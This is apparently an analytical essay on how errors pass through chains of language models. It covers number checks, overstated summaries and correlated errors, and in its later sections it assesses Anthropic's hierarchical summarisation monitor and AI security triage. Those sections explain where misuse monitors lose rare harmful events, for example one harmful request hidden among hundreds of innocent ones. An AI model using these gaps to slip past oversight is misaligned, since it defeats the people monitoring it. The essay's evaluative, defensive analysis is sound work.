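The number check in the first experiment used three references: FinanceBench's correct answers, the passages from the filings that support them, and the Researcher's output before the program altered it. The unaltered output contains the original of every figure the program changed. Singh and Pawar don't list the references again for the checks between stages, but they describe the same kind of check, which accepts a difference of 2 percent instead of 1.

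If those checks used the same references, they had an advantage that no working pipeline has, because when a Researcher misreads a filing on its own, there is no earlier, correct version of its output. The 16.2 percent would then be closer to what a check could achieve with the correct answers available than to what a pipeline's owner should expect.

Checking a figure against the filing instead is a weak test if the program searches the whole filing for a matching number. Suppose a filing contains 1,000 different numbers, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between a thousand and a billion. A false figure in that range has about a 94 percent chance of lying within 2 percent of at least one of them. With 100 numbers, the chance is 25 percent. Requiring an exact match would let fewer false figures through, but it would also reject every figure that the cheap model had rounded. It's better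 to have the cheap model name the line and year for each figure it passes on, so that the program can look in the right place.

Singh and Pawar report only one false alarm among 266 interventions by the checks. That rate may not cover every flag the checks raised, because 266 is also the number of planted errors they caught. An Analyst's text contains many growth rates and ratios that appear in no reference, and the paper doesn't explain how the checks treated them.

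### Why the escape rates don't multiply

Singh and Pawar call the share of errors that a check misses its escape rate. The rates were 24.6 percent at the first hand-over, 48.3 at the second and 89.3 at the third. They multiply these to predict how many errors survive:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106.

The measured figure was 16.2 percent, and they attribute the difference to checks that missed reformatted numbers, such as "$71.2 billion" rewritten as "71.2B".

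Multiplying is valid only with the right rates. If *E*<sub>1</sub>, *E*<sub>2</sub> and *E*<sub>3</sub> stand for escaping each check, then

*P*(*E*<sub>1</sub>, *E*<sub>2</sub>, *E*<sub>3</sub>) = *P*(*E*<sub>1</sub>) · *P*(*E*<sub>2</sub> | *E*<sub>1</sub>) · *P*(*E*<sub>3</sub> | *E*<sub>1</sub>, *E*<sub>2</sub>).

The second factor has to be measured on the errors that escaped the first check, and the third on those that escaped both. Anand and Singh (2026) define their catch rate in this conditional way in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, a purely mathematical study of checks in such chains. They also warn that results which assume independence don't automatically hold when failures are correlated.

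Singh and Pawar's rates are shares of all 346 errors. The three checks caught 75.4, 51.7 and 10.7 percent, or 261, 179 and 37 errors. The second check's confidence interval, 46.2 to 57.2 percent, also fits a sample of that size. A sample of only the 85 errors that escaped the first check would give an interval about twice as wide.

Together the three checks caught 266 errors, or 76.9 percent. The first check caught 261 of them, so the second and third added only five. If the checks had been independent, the second and third would have caught 48 of the 85 errors that the first missed. Instead, 80 errors, or 23.1 percent, escaped all three checks, more than twice as many as the formula predicts. The same program made all three checks, so if it couldn't read a number format at the first hand-over, it would often fail to read it at the next.

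Only 16.2 percent of the false figures were in the final report, fewer than the 23.1 percent that no check caught, because false figures also drop out as each model rewrites the text. At least 24 of the 80 must have been lost this way. The formula leaves out this loss. Without checks every escape rate is 1, so it predicts that all errors survive, whereas 60.7 percent did. This omission raises the prediction and partly offsets the formula's other mistake, which lowers it, so the predicted 10.6 percent is fairly close to the actual 16.2 percent.

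The third escape rate is misleading for another reason. Singh and Pawar take 89.3 percent as evidence that an error is almost beyond recovery once it is part of a narrative. But by the time the third check ran, most of the false figures had already gone. Dividing the errors each check caught by those still present gives a different picture:

| Output checked | False figures still present | Caught by the check | Caught, as a share of those present |
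|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 96.8% | 75.4% | 78% |
| Analyst | 70.2% | 51.7% | 74% |
| Writer | 24.6% | 10.7% | 43% |

The last column is rough, because the checks may have counted some figures differently from the measure of presence. The figures that remain at the third check are also likely to be the difficult ones. Narrative does seem to make errors harder to catch, but the 89.3 percent figure greatly overstates the effect. In the first experiment, where no earlier check had corrected anything, the number check found 65.0 percent of the errors in the Writer's text.

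Singh and Pawar advise owners to invest in the first check, which they value above the other two combined. *Cognitive Cells* (2026), which proposes a framework for groups of small models, likewise recommends putting more checks early in a chain. It reasons from the usual formula for a chain of *L* stages with error rates ε<sub>*l*</sub>,

1 − (1 − ε<sub>1</sub>)(1 − ε<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − ε<sub>*L*</sub>),

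in which one error at any stage spoils the result. Four stages that each fail 5 percent of the time would fail 18.5 percent of the time together. The formula gives every stage the same weight, however, so the case for early checks has to rest on errors being easier to find there.

The data on the second check complicate this advice. The first check caught 75.4 percent of the errors, yet 70.2 percent of the false figures were still in the Analyst's output, compared with 92.2 percent in the chain without checks. The large drop came one stage later, to 24.6 percent in the Writer's text, compared with 65.9 percent without checks. The second check mostly flagged errors that the first had already flagged, but many of these were still in the text, so the second reminder may have led to their removal. Alternatively, the Analyst may have mentioned the false figure alongside the correction, and the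 Writer may then have removed it. Singh and Pawar don't report a run with only the first check, which would settle this.

Later checks also have to deal with new errors, which this experiment leaves out because it planted all of its errors after the first stage. In Anand and Singh's model, each stage spoils its output with probability *g*, and a check catches an inherited error with probability ρ. If *m*<sub>*t*</sub> is the share of bad outputs at stage *t*, then

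*m*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *g* + (1 − *g*)(1 − ρ)*m*<sub>*t*</sub>.

In a long chain, this share approaches *g*/(*g* + ρ − *g*ρ). That limit is 6.5 percent if *g* = 0.05 and every hand-over has a check as good as Singh and Pawar's first one. Without checks, the share approaches 100 percent. Even perfect checks would leave 5 percent, because the last stage makes its own errors after the last check.

### An expensive model at the end

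If an owner replaced the Reviewer with a stronger, more expensive model that receives only the Writer's text, it would probably notice more impossible percentages and contradictory figures than GPT-4o, which found 53.2 percent of the planted errors in that role. But if the text gives Boeing's cost as $71.2 billion and nothing else in the text contradicts it, the model can correct the figure only if it remembers the right one. Otherwise it may keep the wrong figure and explain the headwinds more persuasively.

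Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) found in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* that models can often recognise their own false claims when shown them separately. GPT-4 identified 87 percent of the incorrect claims it had made to justify wrong answers. It may therefore help to have the expensive model list the claims in the narrative and examine them one at a time. This works only for claims the model has the knowledge to judge, and examining Boeing's cost in isolation doesn't supply the right amount.

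Most pipelines with one cheap and one expensive model are better placed to catch errors than this chain, because the expensive model receives the cheap model's figures directly. The equivalent point in this chain is the Researcher's hand-over, where GPT-4o found 72.0 percent of the errors and Qwen found 87.0 percent. The owner of a longer chain can get the same benefit by using the expensive model earlier, so that it does the calculation and the writing while cheap models only extract figures. This should cost little, because the Researcher's output is short compared with the filings.

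If the expensive model has to stay at the end, the owner can send it the narrative and the Researcher's figures, with the line and year in the filing for each figure. The model can then look up the few figures on which the conclusion depends instead of rereading the whole source. Singh and Pawar name structured hand-overs and citations as an alternative to their checks but didn't test that alternative.

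The expensive model's own judgement would still be useful alongside a reference. In the final reports of the first experiment, the number check alone found 67.1 percent of the errors, and adding those flagged by GPT-4o raised this to 76.3 percent, or 32 more errors. Without a false-alarm rate for GPT-4o, nobody can tell how many of those 32 it recognised as errors and how many it caught just by flagging a lot. The errors were also random changes to numbers, and a cheap model's own distortions may look more natural.

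## Summaries that overstate, and whether the stronger model notices

Language models also distort their sources without anyone planting an error. Their research summaries often drop the words that limit a finding, so a tentative result reads like an established one. The numbers can all be right, so a program that checks them against the source may miss the distortion.

### From 40 patients to "the drug works"

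Suppose a medical paper contains this (invented) sentence:

> In 40 adults with mild asthma, the drug may have reduced night-time symptoms over six weeks, compared with placebo.

A cheap model summarises it as "The drug works for asthma." Each missing phrase would have told the expensive model something about where the finding stops:

| Lost words | What the next reader would have learned |
|---|---|
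| "40" | The estimate is rough. If 20 people took the drug and none had a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 14 percent |
| "adults with mild asthma" | The trial included no children and no severe cases |
| "may have" | The researchers weren't sure that the drug caused the improvement |
| "night-time symptoms" | The result doesn't cover asthma attacks or hospital stays |
| "over six weeks" | Nobody knows from this trial whether the benefit lasts |
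| "compared with placebo" | The drug may be worse than an ordinary inhaler |

Omitting all these phrases distorts the summary. If a doctor then asks whether a child with severe asthma should switch from an inhaler to this drug, the summary seems to give a reason to switch, but the trial gives none.

### How often summaries claim too much

In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. One summary, from Llama 3.3 70B, called the diabetes drug dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people. The original abstract reported only that two particular weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks.

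The models summarised 200 abstracts from science and medical journals, and some also summarised 100 full medical articles. No second model used the summaries. The researchers counted a conclusion as generalised if it made an unquantified claim about a whole category ("parental warmth is protective"), was in the present tense, or recommended an action.

Medical experts had already summarised the 100 articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in a model's summary as in an expert's (95 percent confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The paper describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which overstates the difference. If 40 percent of the experts' summaries contained such a conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 76 percent of the models' summaries did, less than twice the experts' rate.

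The 100 medical abstracts give a clearer picture. Only 20 of the originals contained a generalised conclusion, but many more of the summaries did:

| Model | Simple request | "Step by step" request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
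| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Newer models mostly did worse than older ones. The Claude models were the main exception, since their summaries were not significantly broader than the abstracts. Asking for accuracy made summaries broader for every model in the table except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people who think of a pink elephant because someone told them not to. A simpler explanation is that the request may have produced longer summaries, which have more chances to include a broad claim.

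These counts include many harmless changes. One abstract reported that coffee "did not result in" significantly more premature heartbeats, and the summary counted as broader because it used "does not". In all eight comparisons in the detailed results for the older models, the number of summaries broader than their abstracts equals the number that switched from past to present tense, so the headline rate for these models is a rate of tense changes. It shows that models readily drop a limit on a claim, but it's a poor estimate of how many summaries would mislead a doctor.

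### Certainty in newer models

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication with 2026 models, but it measures certainty instead of breadth. Models rewrote 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports, and GPT-5.4-mini judged whether the original or the rewrite sounded more certain. Its judgements matched the average human judgement better than a typical single person's did, although people agreed rather poorly with one another.

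The researchers tested larger models on two of the tasks. These are the shares of rewritten sentences that were more certain than the original:

| Model | Science finding rewritten as news | Radiology sentence paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 19.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 23.2% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.1% | 9.8% |
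| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 16.2% |

The radiology task is closer to a filter's work, because news style itself encourages strong claims. On that task the middle-sized model did best in both families, so buying the largest model wouldn't solve the problem. The expensive model can also add its own overstatement when it writes the answer. When Haiku 4.5 paraphrased its own radiology sentences repeatedly, the share that sounded more certain than the original rose from 20 percent after one pass to 40 percent after five. (If each pass had strengthened a random fifth of the sentences, the share would have reached 67 percent, so some sentences seem to resist.)

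Rates were lower for whole documents. Models changed the certainty of 2 to 5 percent of sentences in full radiology reports and 15 to 25 percent of claims in research abstracts. Belem and colleagues haven't checked their document-level measure against human judgements, so these figures are provisional.

Lowering the temperature does not reliably prevent overstatement. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76 percent lower at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model choose its most likely words, but Belem and colleagues found that the same setting increased distortion. Telling the models to preserve meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original certainty helped somewhat. The share of paraphrased scientific findings that became more certain fell from 26.7 to 19.4 percent, but 40.1 percent still became either more or less certain, down from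 50.6 percent.

### A second model reads the summary

Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, tested something close to a two-stage pipeline. They used 30 abstracts containing spin, meaning that each made a cancer treatment look good even though the trial had found no significant effect on the main outcome. Earlier researchers had written a neutral version of each. Twenty-two models, some with only 7 billion parameters, wrote plain-language summaries of both versions. Three models that were good at detecting spin then read the summaries and rated the treatment's benefit from 0 to 10.

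Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated summaries of the spun abstracts 2.47 points higher, GPT-4o Mini rated them 3.59 points higher, and OpenBioLLM 70B rated them 4.32 points higher. The gap depended much more on which model read the summary than on which model wrote it.

When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet directly whether an abstract contained spin, it was right 97 percent of the time. But the models were also swayed by spin when they read the abstracts themselves, which included the statistics that expose it and that a plain-language summary may leave out. Human experts' ratings of benefit rose by 0.71 points with spin, and every model's rose by more. So a stronger model may be able to detect an overstatement and still rely on it when its task is to answer a question and nobody has asked it to check.

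Models also seem to read broad claims more broadly than specialists do. For Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, 432 people and two models rated one-sentence conclusions on five-point scales. For unqualified claims such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", the differences from laypeople's ratings were:

| Reader | How broadly the claim applies | How credible it is |
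|---|---|---|
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

If a cheap model drops a qualifier, the expensive model is less likely than a specialist to supply the missing caution. When asked which wording best reports a significant result, ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified one in 52 percent of its answers, compared with only 6 percent of human participants.

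Sometimes the qualifier reaches the model but doesn't affect its conclusion. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* describes a case in which GPT-5 was asked whether a shoulder operation helps patients with muscular dystrophy. GPT-5 wrote that no randomised trials existed, but answered "yes" instead of "no evidence".

### When the text contradicts what the model knows

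An expensive model might catch a false summary because it remembers the truth. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Trust Context*, tested this with 300 questions whose accompanying passage contained an altered answer. For example, a census of 2006 might become one of 1966 or, absurdly, 2106. The table compares the models' accuracy with what they would have scored from memory:

| Model | From memory alone | With altered passages | Smallest alterations | Largest alterations |
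|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 48.0% | 16.3% | 8.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o | 50.0% | 42.3% | 23.3% | 61.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.7% | 43.0% | 26.7% | 63.5% |

The stronger models resisted much better than Haiku did, which supports putting the expensive model last. But when the alteration was small, they too lost about half of the answers they could have given from memory. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports a similar effect when a model judged wrong answers attributed to someone else. Its average confidence was 0.31 in the most plausible wrong answers and 0.06 in unrelated ones.

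How well the model knew the fact also mattered. Zhou and colleagues asked each question 32 times without the passage to see how often the model recalled the answer. When it rarely or never recalled the answer, it followed the altered passage more than 70 percent of the time, even when the alteration was blatant.

An overstated summary presents both difficulties. "The drug works" is close to what the trial found, and the expensive model has probably never seen the trial, so it remembers nothing that conflicts with the claim. These experiments therefore probably make the expensive model look better at catching overstatement than it is.

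The model's confidence is also a poor warning once it has read the text. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) looked at questions that models answered correctly until they received misleading text. The models showed less uncertainty in their wrong answers than in their earlier correct ones. Doubt doesn't show in the writing either. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had models write sentences from true and false facts. The sentences were only 0.05 points less faithful to the false facts than to the true ones on a five-point scale. This faithfulness is useful in a filter that has to report surprising facts, but unhelpful in an expensive model that receives a false summary.

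Confidence measured before reading is more useful. When a model was at least 90 percent confident without the passage, the chance that it could reliably recall the fact was above 88 percent. Zhou and colleagues used this confidence in a repair method. One copy of the model generates arguments for the passage, a second generates arguments against it without seeing it, and a third decides whether to accept it. If the third copy rejects the passage, the system answers from memory when the model's confidence before reading was high, and otherwise abstains.

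The repair sometimes rejects correct passages, so its value depends on how often the passages are wrong. If it gains *G* points on altered passages and loses *L* points on correct ones, it pays only when the share of wrong passages exceeds *L*/(*G* + *L*):

| Model | Gain on altered passages | Loss on correct passages | Pays if the share of wrong passages exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 33.6 | 4.3 | 11% |
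| GPT-4o | 12.2 | 4.7 | 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.9 | 7.6 | 61% |

Half of the passages in the test were wrong. A filter worth using makes far fewer errors than that, so with a strong reader this repair would usually lower accuracy. But the calculation counts an abstention as a wrong answer, and in a pipeline an abstention could send the model back to the source.

Longer debates can reduce accuracy. In a simpler version, where the judge saw the passage, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on the smallest alterations fell from 46.7 percent after one round to 3.3 percent after five.

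### Two models with the same wrong answer

An expensive model may make the same mistake as the cheap one even if it doesn't rely on the summary. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

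More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Models from the same company also agreed more, by 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second, other things being equal. This is a small reason not to pair a company's cheap model with its expensive one.

The 60 percent figure is not the share of a cheap model's errors that an expensive one would repeat. That share is

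*P*(expensive model wrong | cheap model wrong) × *P*(same answer | both wrong).

Correlated errors weaken the expensive model's check on the cheap model but don't eliminate it. Suppose the expensive model also gets 30 percent of the cheap model's failures wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60 percent of those cases. It would then repeat 0.3 × 0.6 = 18 percent of the cheap model's errors and could notice the other 82 percent. If the wrong answers were random, it would repeat 10 percent.

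Some of the agreement may also come from the questions. Models tend to choose the same plausible wrong option, and if the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on a correct answer that the key marks as an error. As models improve, such questions make up a larger share of the remaining "errors", which could explain part of the trend towards similar mistakes.

Kim and colleagues also used strong models' answers to grade other models, which is much like having an expensive model check a cheap one without the source. The strong models consistently overrated the weaker ones because they marked shared mistakes as correct. In a pipeline, the expensive model also tends to defer to the cheap one, since it usually sees the cheap model's claim before assessing the question itself. Overstatement is more a shared tendency than a shared wrong answer. Opus 4.7 strengthened almost a third of the scientific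 findings it rewrote as news, so it may not notice when Haiku has strengthened a claim.

### What the filter can pass on

As with false figures, conflicting evidence in the summary can expose an overstatement. "The drug works" looks doubtful next to "no significant difference, *P* = 0.43". In *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, GPT models judged whether 250 cancer trials had positive results. The scores combine precision and recall, with 1 as the maximum:

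| Model | Conclusions only | Methods, results and conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| GPT-o1 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The stronger models gained more from the added evidence. It is therefore reasonable to hope that a better model will notice contradictions if the filter passes on the material that reveals them.

Yun and colleagues also reduced the effect of spin by telling models to decide whether an abstract contained it before rating the treatment. Averaged over all 22 models, the effect on the rating fell from 3.38 points to 1.14. They also tried adding a label that stated whether the abstract contained spin. A correct label reduced the effect to 1.94 points, and a label based on the model's own earlier judgement reduced it to 2.59.

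The results were weaker on a second set of 150 abstracts from other fields, where GPT-4o had written the neutral versions. The effect there was 1.99 points without a label, 1.05 with a correct label and 2.00 with the model's own. On average, the models' own labels were right 67 percent of the time on the first set and 60 percent on the second. A warning from a cheap filter would also rest on the filter's own judgement, so it would probably help only if the filter detects overstatement well. The models tested also had the full abstract, which an expensive model behind a summarising filter would not have.

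A numerical confidence score from the filter seems less promising, because it can't separate good summaries from bad ones if both get the same score. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models reported an average confidence of 94 percent, however good or bad their explanations were.

The filter can preserve the source's uncertainty by copying its wording. In Peters and colleagues' ratings, wording such as "might" or "the study suggests" lowered the perceived breadth of a claim by 0.30 points on average, and the two models responded to it much as laypeople did. A program can check the copied wording against the source, and having Opus 5.5 read a 60-word quotation costs about 0.03 cents.

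But the filter has to quote the right sentence. Authors often state a finding most strongly in the parts of a paper that a filter is most likely to read. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields, a model judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. It's safer to quote the sentence that reports the measurements than the one that draws the conclusion.

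An owner can also replace the free-form summary with a form that has separate fields for the population, sample size, duration, comparison, result and any hedge in the paper. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* found few distortions when models extracted evidence in a structured way, and most of those came from the smaller models. The structure may have helped, though a direct comparison with free-form summaries would be better evidence. A form also makes some omissions visible. An empty duration field shows the expensive model that something is missing, so it can request the passage, whereas a summary like "The drug works for asthma" gives no sign that the trial lasted six weeks.

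## Rare events lost in summaries of summaries

An overstated summary of a paper at least shows the expensive model that the paper exists. Some systems then condense hundreds of summaries into one report, and whoever reads the report won't learn from it about any item it omits. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes such a system, which Anthropic built to detect misuse of "computer use", a feature that lets a Claude model operate a computer for its user.

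### Two rounds of summaries

A request to click a button on a web page may come from someone testing software or from a click farm, which fakes clicks to defraud advertisers. A single interaction looks the same in both cases, but a few hundred from the same user usually look different.

Anthropic's system therefore summarises twice, a method Anthropic calls hierarchical summarisation. A language model first reduces each interaction, which may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, to a summary of a few hundred tokens. The summary covers the user's intent, any real-world effects and details such as the language. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern, citing representative interactions. It also assigns one of several tiers of harm described in its instructions, and this tier helps determine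 what Anthropic's staff review.

The method can reveal a click farm that a classifier judging one interaction at a time would miss. It can also detect harms that the instructions don't explicitly cover, because the model is instructed to flag any overtly harmful use. For example, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives. Two months later, Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (2025) listed the method as one of the ways the company enforces its rules on computer use.

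The summariser Anthropic checked was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is capable but not especially cheap, and people made the final decision. The results therefore don't show how well a much cheaper summariser would have done. Today's cheap models may well match Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but an owner would have to repeat the check to find out.

### What 96 and 98 percent leave open

Members of Anthropic's Safeguards team compared first-round summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96 percent of the summaries accurate enough, and 98 percent complete enough, to decide whether the use was harmful.

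These are good results, but they don't give the system's recall for rare events. Suppose one interaction in 10,000 is harmful, so a million interactions include 100 harmful ones. If 98 percent of the summaries are complete enough, 20,000 are not, and all 100 harmful interactions could be among them. Let *r* be the share of interactions that are harmful, *f<sub>h</sub>* the share of harmful interactions with inadequate summaries, and *f<sub>o</sub>* the same share for ordinary ones. The overall failure rate is

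*f* = *r*·*f<sub>h</sub>* + (1 − *r*)·*f<sub>o</sub>*.

If *r* = 0.0001, losing every harmful interaction rather than none changes *f* by 0.01 percentage points.

Anthropic's sample was better than a random one for this purpose because it included internal red-teaming, in which staff deliberately try to misuse the feature. However, Sumers and colleagues don't report the sample's size or a separate result for the harmful interactions.

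Harmful interactions may also be harder to summarise than ordinary ones. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) offers indirect evidence. Language models summarised 1,000 opinions at a time, and a scoring model rated from 0 to 1 how well the summary represented each opinion. The most unusual tenth scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower on average than the rest, compared with a gap of 0.001 to 0.002 when the researchers split the opinions at random. The gap is small, and the scoring model agreed only moderately with human judges. But an opinion in the most unusual tenth is far more common than an event that happens once in 10,000 interactions. A blatant request for explosives is probably easy to summarise when the instructions ask about harm, but harmful interactions that look ordinary are more difficult.

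### One event among hundreds

The 98 percent figure covers only the first round. Suppose a user has 300 interactions, each with a 300-token summary, and the final report is 1,500 tokens long. An even split would leave five tokens for each interaction, so a single odd one appears only if the model singles it out. If the first round keeps the telling detail in 98 percent of cases and the second round mentions it in 80 percent of those, the detail reaches the reviewer in only 78 percent. (All these figures except the 98 percent are invented.)

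*Toward a Theory of Hierarchical Memory for Language Agents* (2026) applies the data processing inequality to systems of this kind, in which each level works only from the one below. A second round of summarizing therefore can't recover a detail that the first round dropped.

Hierarchical summarisation is much better suited to detecting repeated misuse than isolated events. If a click farm produces 300 suspicious summaries and the first round gets a few of them wrong, the pattern is still obvious. But a user who makes 299 innocent requests and one attempt to buy explosives leaves only one trace, so a single bad summary can hide it.

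A second round can still be better than one summary of everything. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise 50 debates from the European Parliament in several ways. With one level, the model summarised each speech separately and then combined the summaries. With two levels, it first merged the speeches' issues, positions, arguments and proposals into four separate summaries. The researchers then scored how faithfully each speaker's contribution could be reconstructed from the final text. Their regression coefficients imply these scores for someone who speaks halfway through a debate:

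| Model | Whole debate at once | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The study used the same model for every step, so it didn't test a cheap model passing its output to an expensive one. When Phi-4 and Gemma summarised a whole debate at once, they left out many of the middle speakers entirely. Asking the models to give all speakers equal attention didn't help. Dividing the work helped, probably because every speech got its own summary first, but the smallest model's score remained very low. The task also favoured unusual items more than monitoring does, since a good debate summary should represent every speaker, while a usage report needn't mention every interaction.

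### A test on malicious tasks

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, tested hierarchical summarisation on their CUAHarm benchmark. Agents received 52 malicious tasks, such as disabling a firewall or stealing passwords. A second model judged each step as it happened and labelled the task malicious if it flagged any step. The four monitoring models (GPT-4o and three generations of Claude Sonnet) detected 77 percent of the tasks on average when they could also see the instruction and the agent's reasoning.

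Summarising the steps and then judging the combined summary improved detection by up to 13 percent, or roughly five to seven of the 52 tasks. Claude 4 Sonnet gained more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which suggests that a weak summariser would gain less.

The benchmark measures detection only on malicious tasks and gives no false-alarm rate, so GPT-4o, the oldest monitor, may have detected the most just by flagging more often. The result supports combining evidence from several steps, but with only malicious tasks, it doesn't test whether summaries preserve one harmful event among hundreds of harmless ones.

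### Attacks that triage models dismiss

More direct evidence comes from computer security, where software raises far more alerts than people can read and a language model dismisses some of them. The model acts as a selecting filter, and human analysts take the place of the expensive model.

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated the logs of a large company over two days with 73 attacks. Ordinary software raised alerts for 39 of them, so the other 34 were already beyond the recall ceiling before a language model read anything. These are the results for the 39:

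| Who decides which alerts analysts see | Attacks lost | False alarms per day | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No language model | 0 | 32.7 | None |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 17 | 2.7 | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite with limits | 11 | 7.3 | $0.14 |
| Gemini 4 | 12 | 3.3 | $1.99 |

Both models removed about 90 percent of the false alarms, but the cheap one lost 44 percent of the detected attacks and the expensive one 31 percent. The difference is only five attacks, so it's weak evidence that paying ten times as much helps. Both models lost attacks because they misclassified real events as harmless, not because they invented evidence.

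The limits in the third row allow the model to dismiss an alert only if it reports at least 90 percent confidence and the software's risk score is below 0.9. Canale then built a better pipeline around the same idea. Its software detected 127 of 209 attacks in three simulations, and 102 of these reached analysts whatever the model decided. Gemini 4 lost none of the remaining 25. It dismissed 109 alerts that showed part of an attack, but each of those attacks had raised another alert, so repeated evidence protected against individual mistakes, as it had with the click farm. In three new simulations, Gemini 4 lost four attacks.

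Models do badly on recorded logs too. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 a set of 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from attacks, and let it search the surrounding logs. They tried five ways of organising the investigation. The best missed 40.4 percent of the attack alerts and the worst 70.2 percent. All five missed the same 26 alerts, but would have shared only about nine misses if their mistakes had been independent. Running the same model again in a different way therefore helps less than one would expect from the individual error rates.

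Many of the mistakes followed an empty search. With one common design, the model dismissed 98.6 percent of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3 percent when at least one search returned something. This is the same error as concluding that a setting doesn't exist because a page doesn't mention it.

Tsegai and colleagues then designed a procedure in which separate model calls propose a decision, challenge it and judge the result, with stronger evidence required to dismiss an alert. It missed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1 percent). It sent analysts 18.4 percent of all alerts, more than the other designs did, but about 95 percent of those were attacks, which made up 18.0 percent of all alerts. Qwen3.5 9B, a much smaller model, did almost as well with the same procedure, so how the work is organised may matter more than model size.

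But the researchers designed the procedure after studying failures on these same alerts, so it may perform worse on new ones. Attacks were also common in this sample, and 220 of the 225 alerts came from two kinds of website scanning. Only two alerts involved an attacker gaining higher privileges, so the result provides almost no evidence about the rarest and most serious events.

Studies in this field often have too few genuine events to measure recall precisely. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 identified 48 of 50 genuine alerts in one dataset and four of five in another. The second result is a recall of 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 28 to 99 percent.

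Fixed rules can find events that a model misses. In *HSMLog* (2026), a small language model found 78 percent of the anomalies in the logs of devices that store encryption keys. Policy rules alone found 21 percent, and the two together found 96 percent, so the model seems to have missed most of the anomalies that the rules caught.

Even when a monitor flags the right record, it may point to the wrong part of it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tested monitors on transcripts of agents. On one of its two tracks, the first flag fell within the harmful part in only 33 to 50 percent of the harmful transcripts. A reviewer who checks only the flagged passage could easily dismiss a real case. The monitors also flagged agents that had refused a harmful request.

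### Recall on the cases people reviewed

Anthropic measured the recall of its harm tiers against its reviewers' judgement. But the reviewers read the usage report first, and opened the cited interactions and a random sample of others only if they agreed that the report indicated possible misuse. If the report left out the one harmful interaction, they had no reason to look further.

Suppose 40 users misuse the feature, and the reports reveal the misuse of 30 of them. The system flags 28 of those 30. The reviewers calculate a recall of 28/30, or 93 percent, although the true figure is 28/40, or 70 percent. In general,

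true recall = measured recall × share of harmful cases that the reviewers can recognise.

The reviewed cases contain no information about the second factor. Improving the instructions until measured recall rises may therefore barely change true recall, because the reports can still omit the same events.

Human reviewers' labels will also omit some events, even if the summaries preserve them. According to *SIR-Bench* (2026), experienced security analysts recognise roughly 85 to 90 percent of genuine incidents.

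### Auditing what the filter discarded

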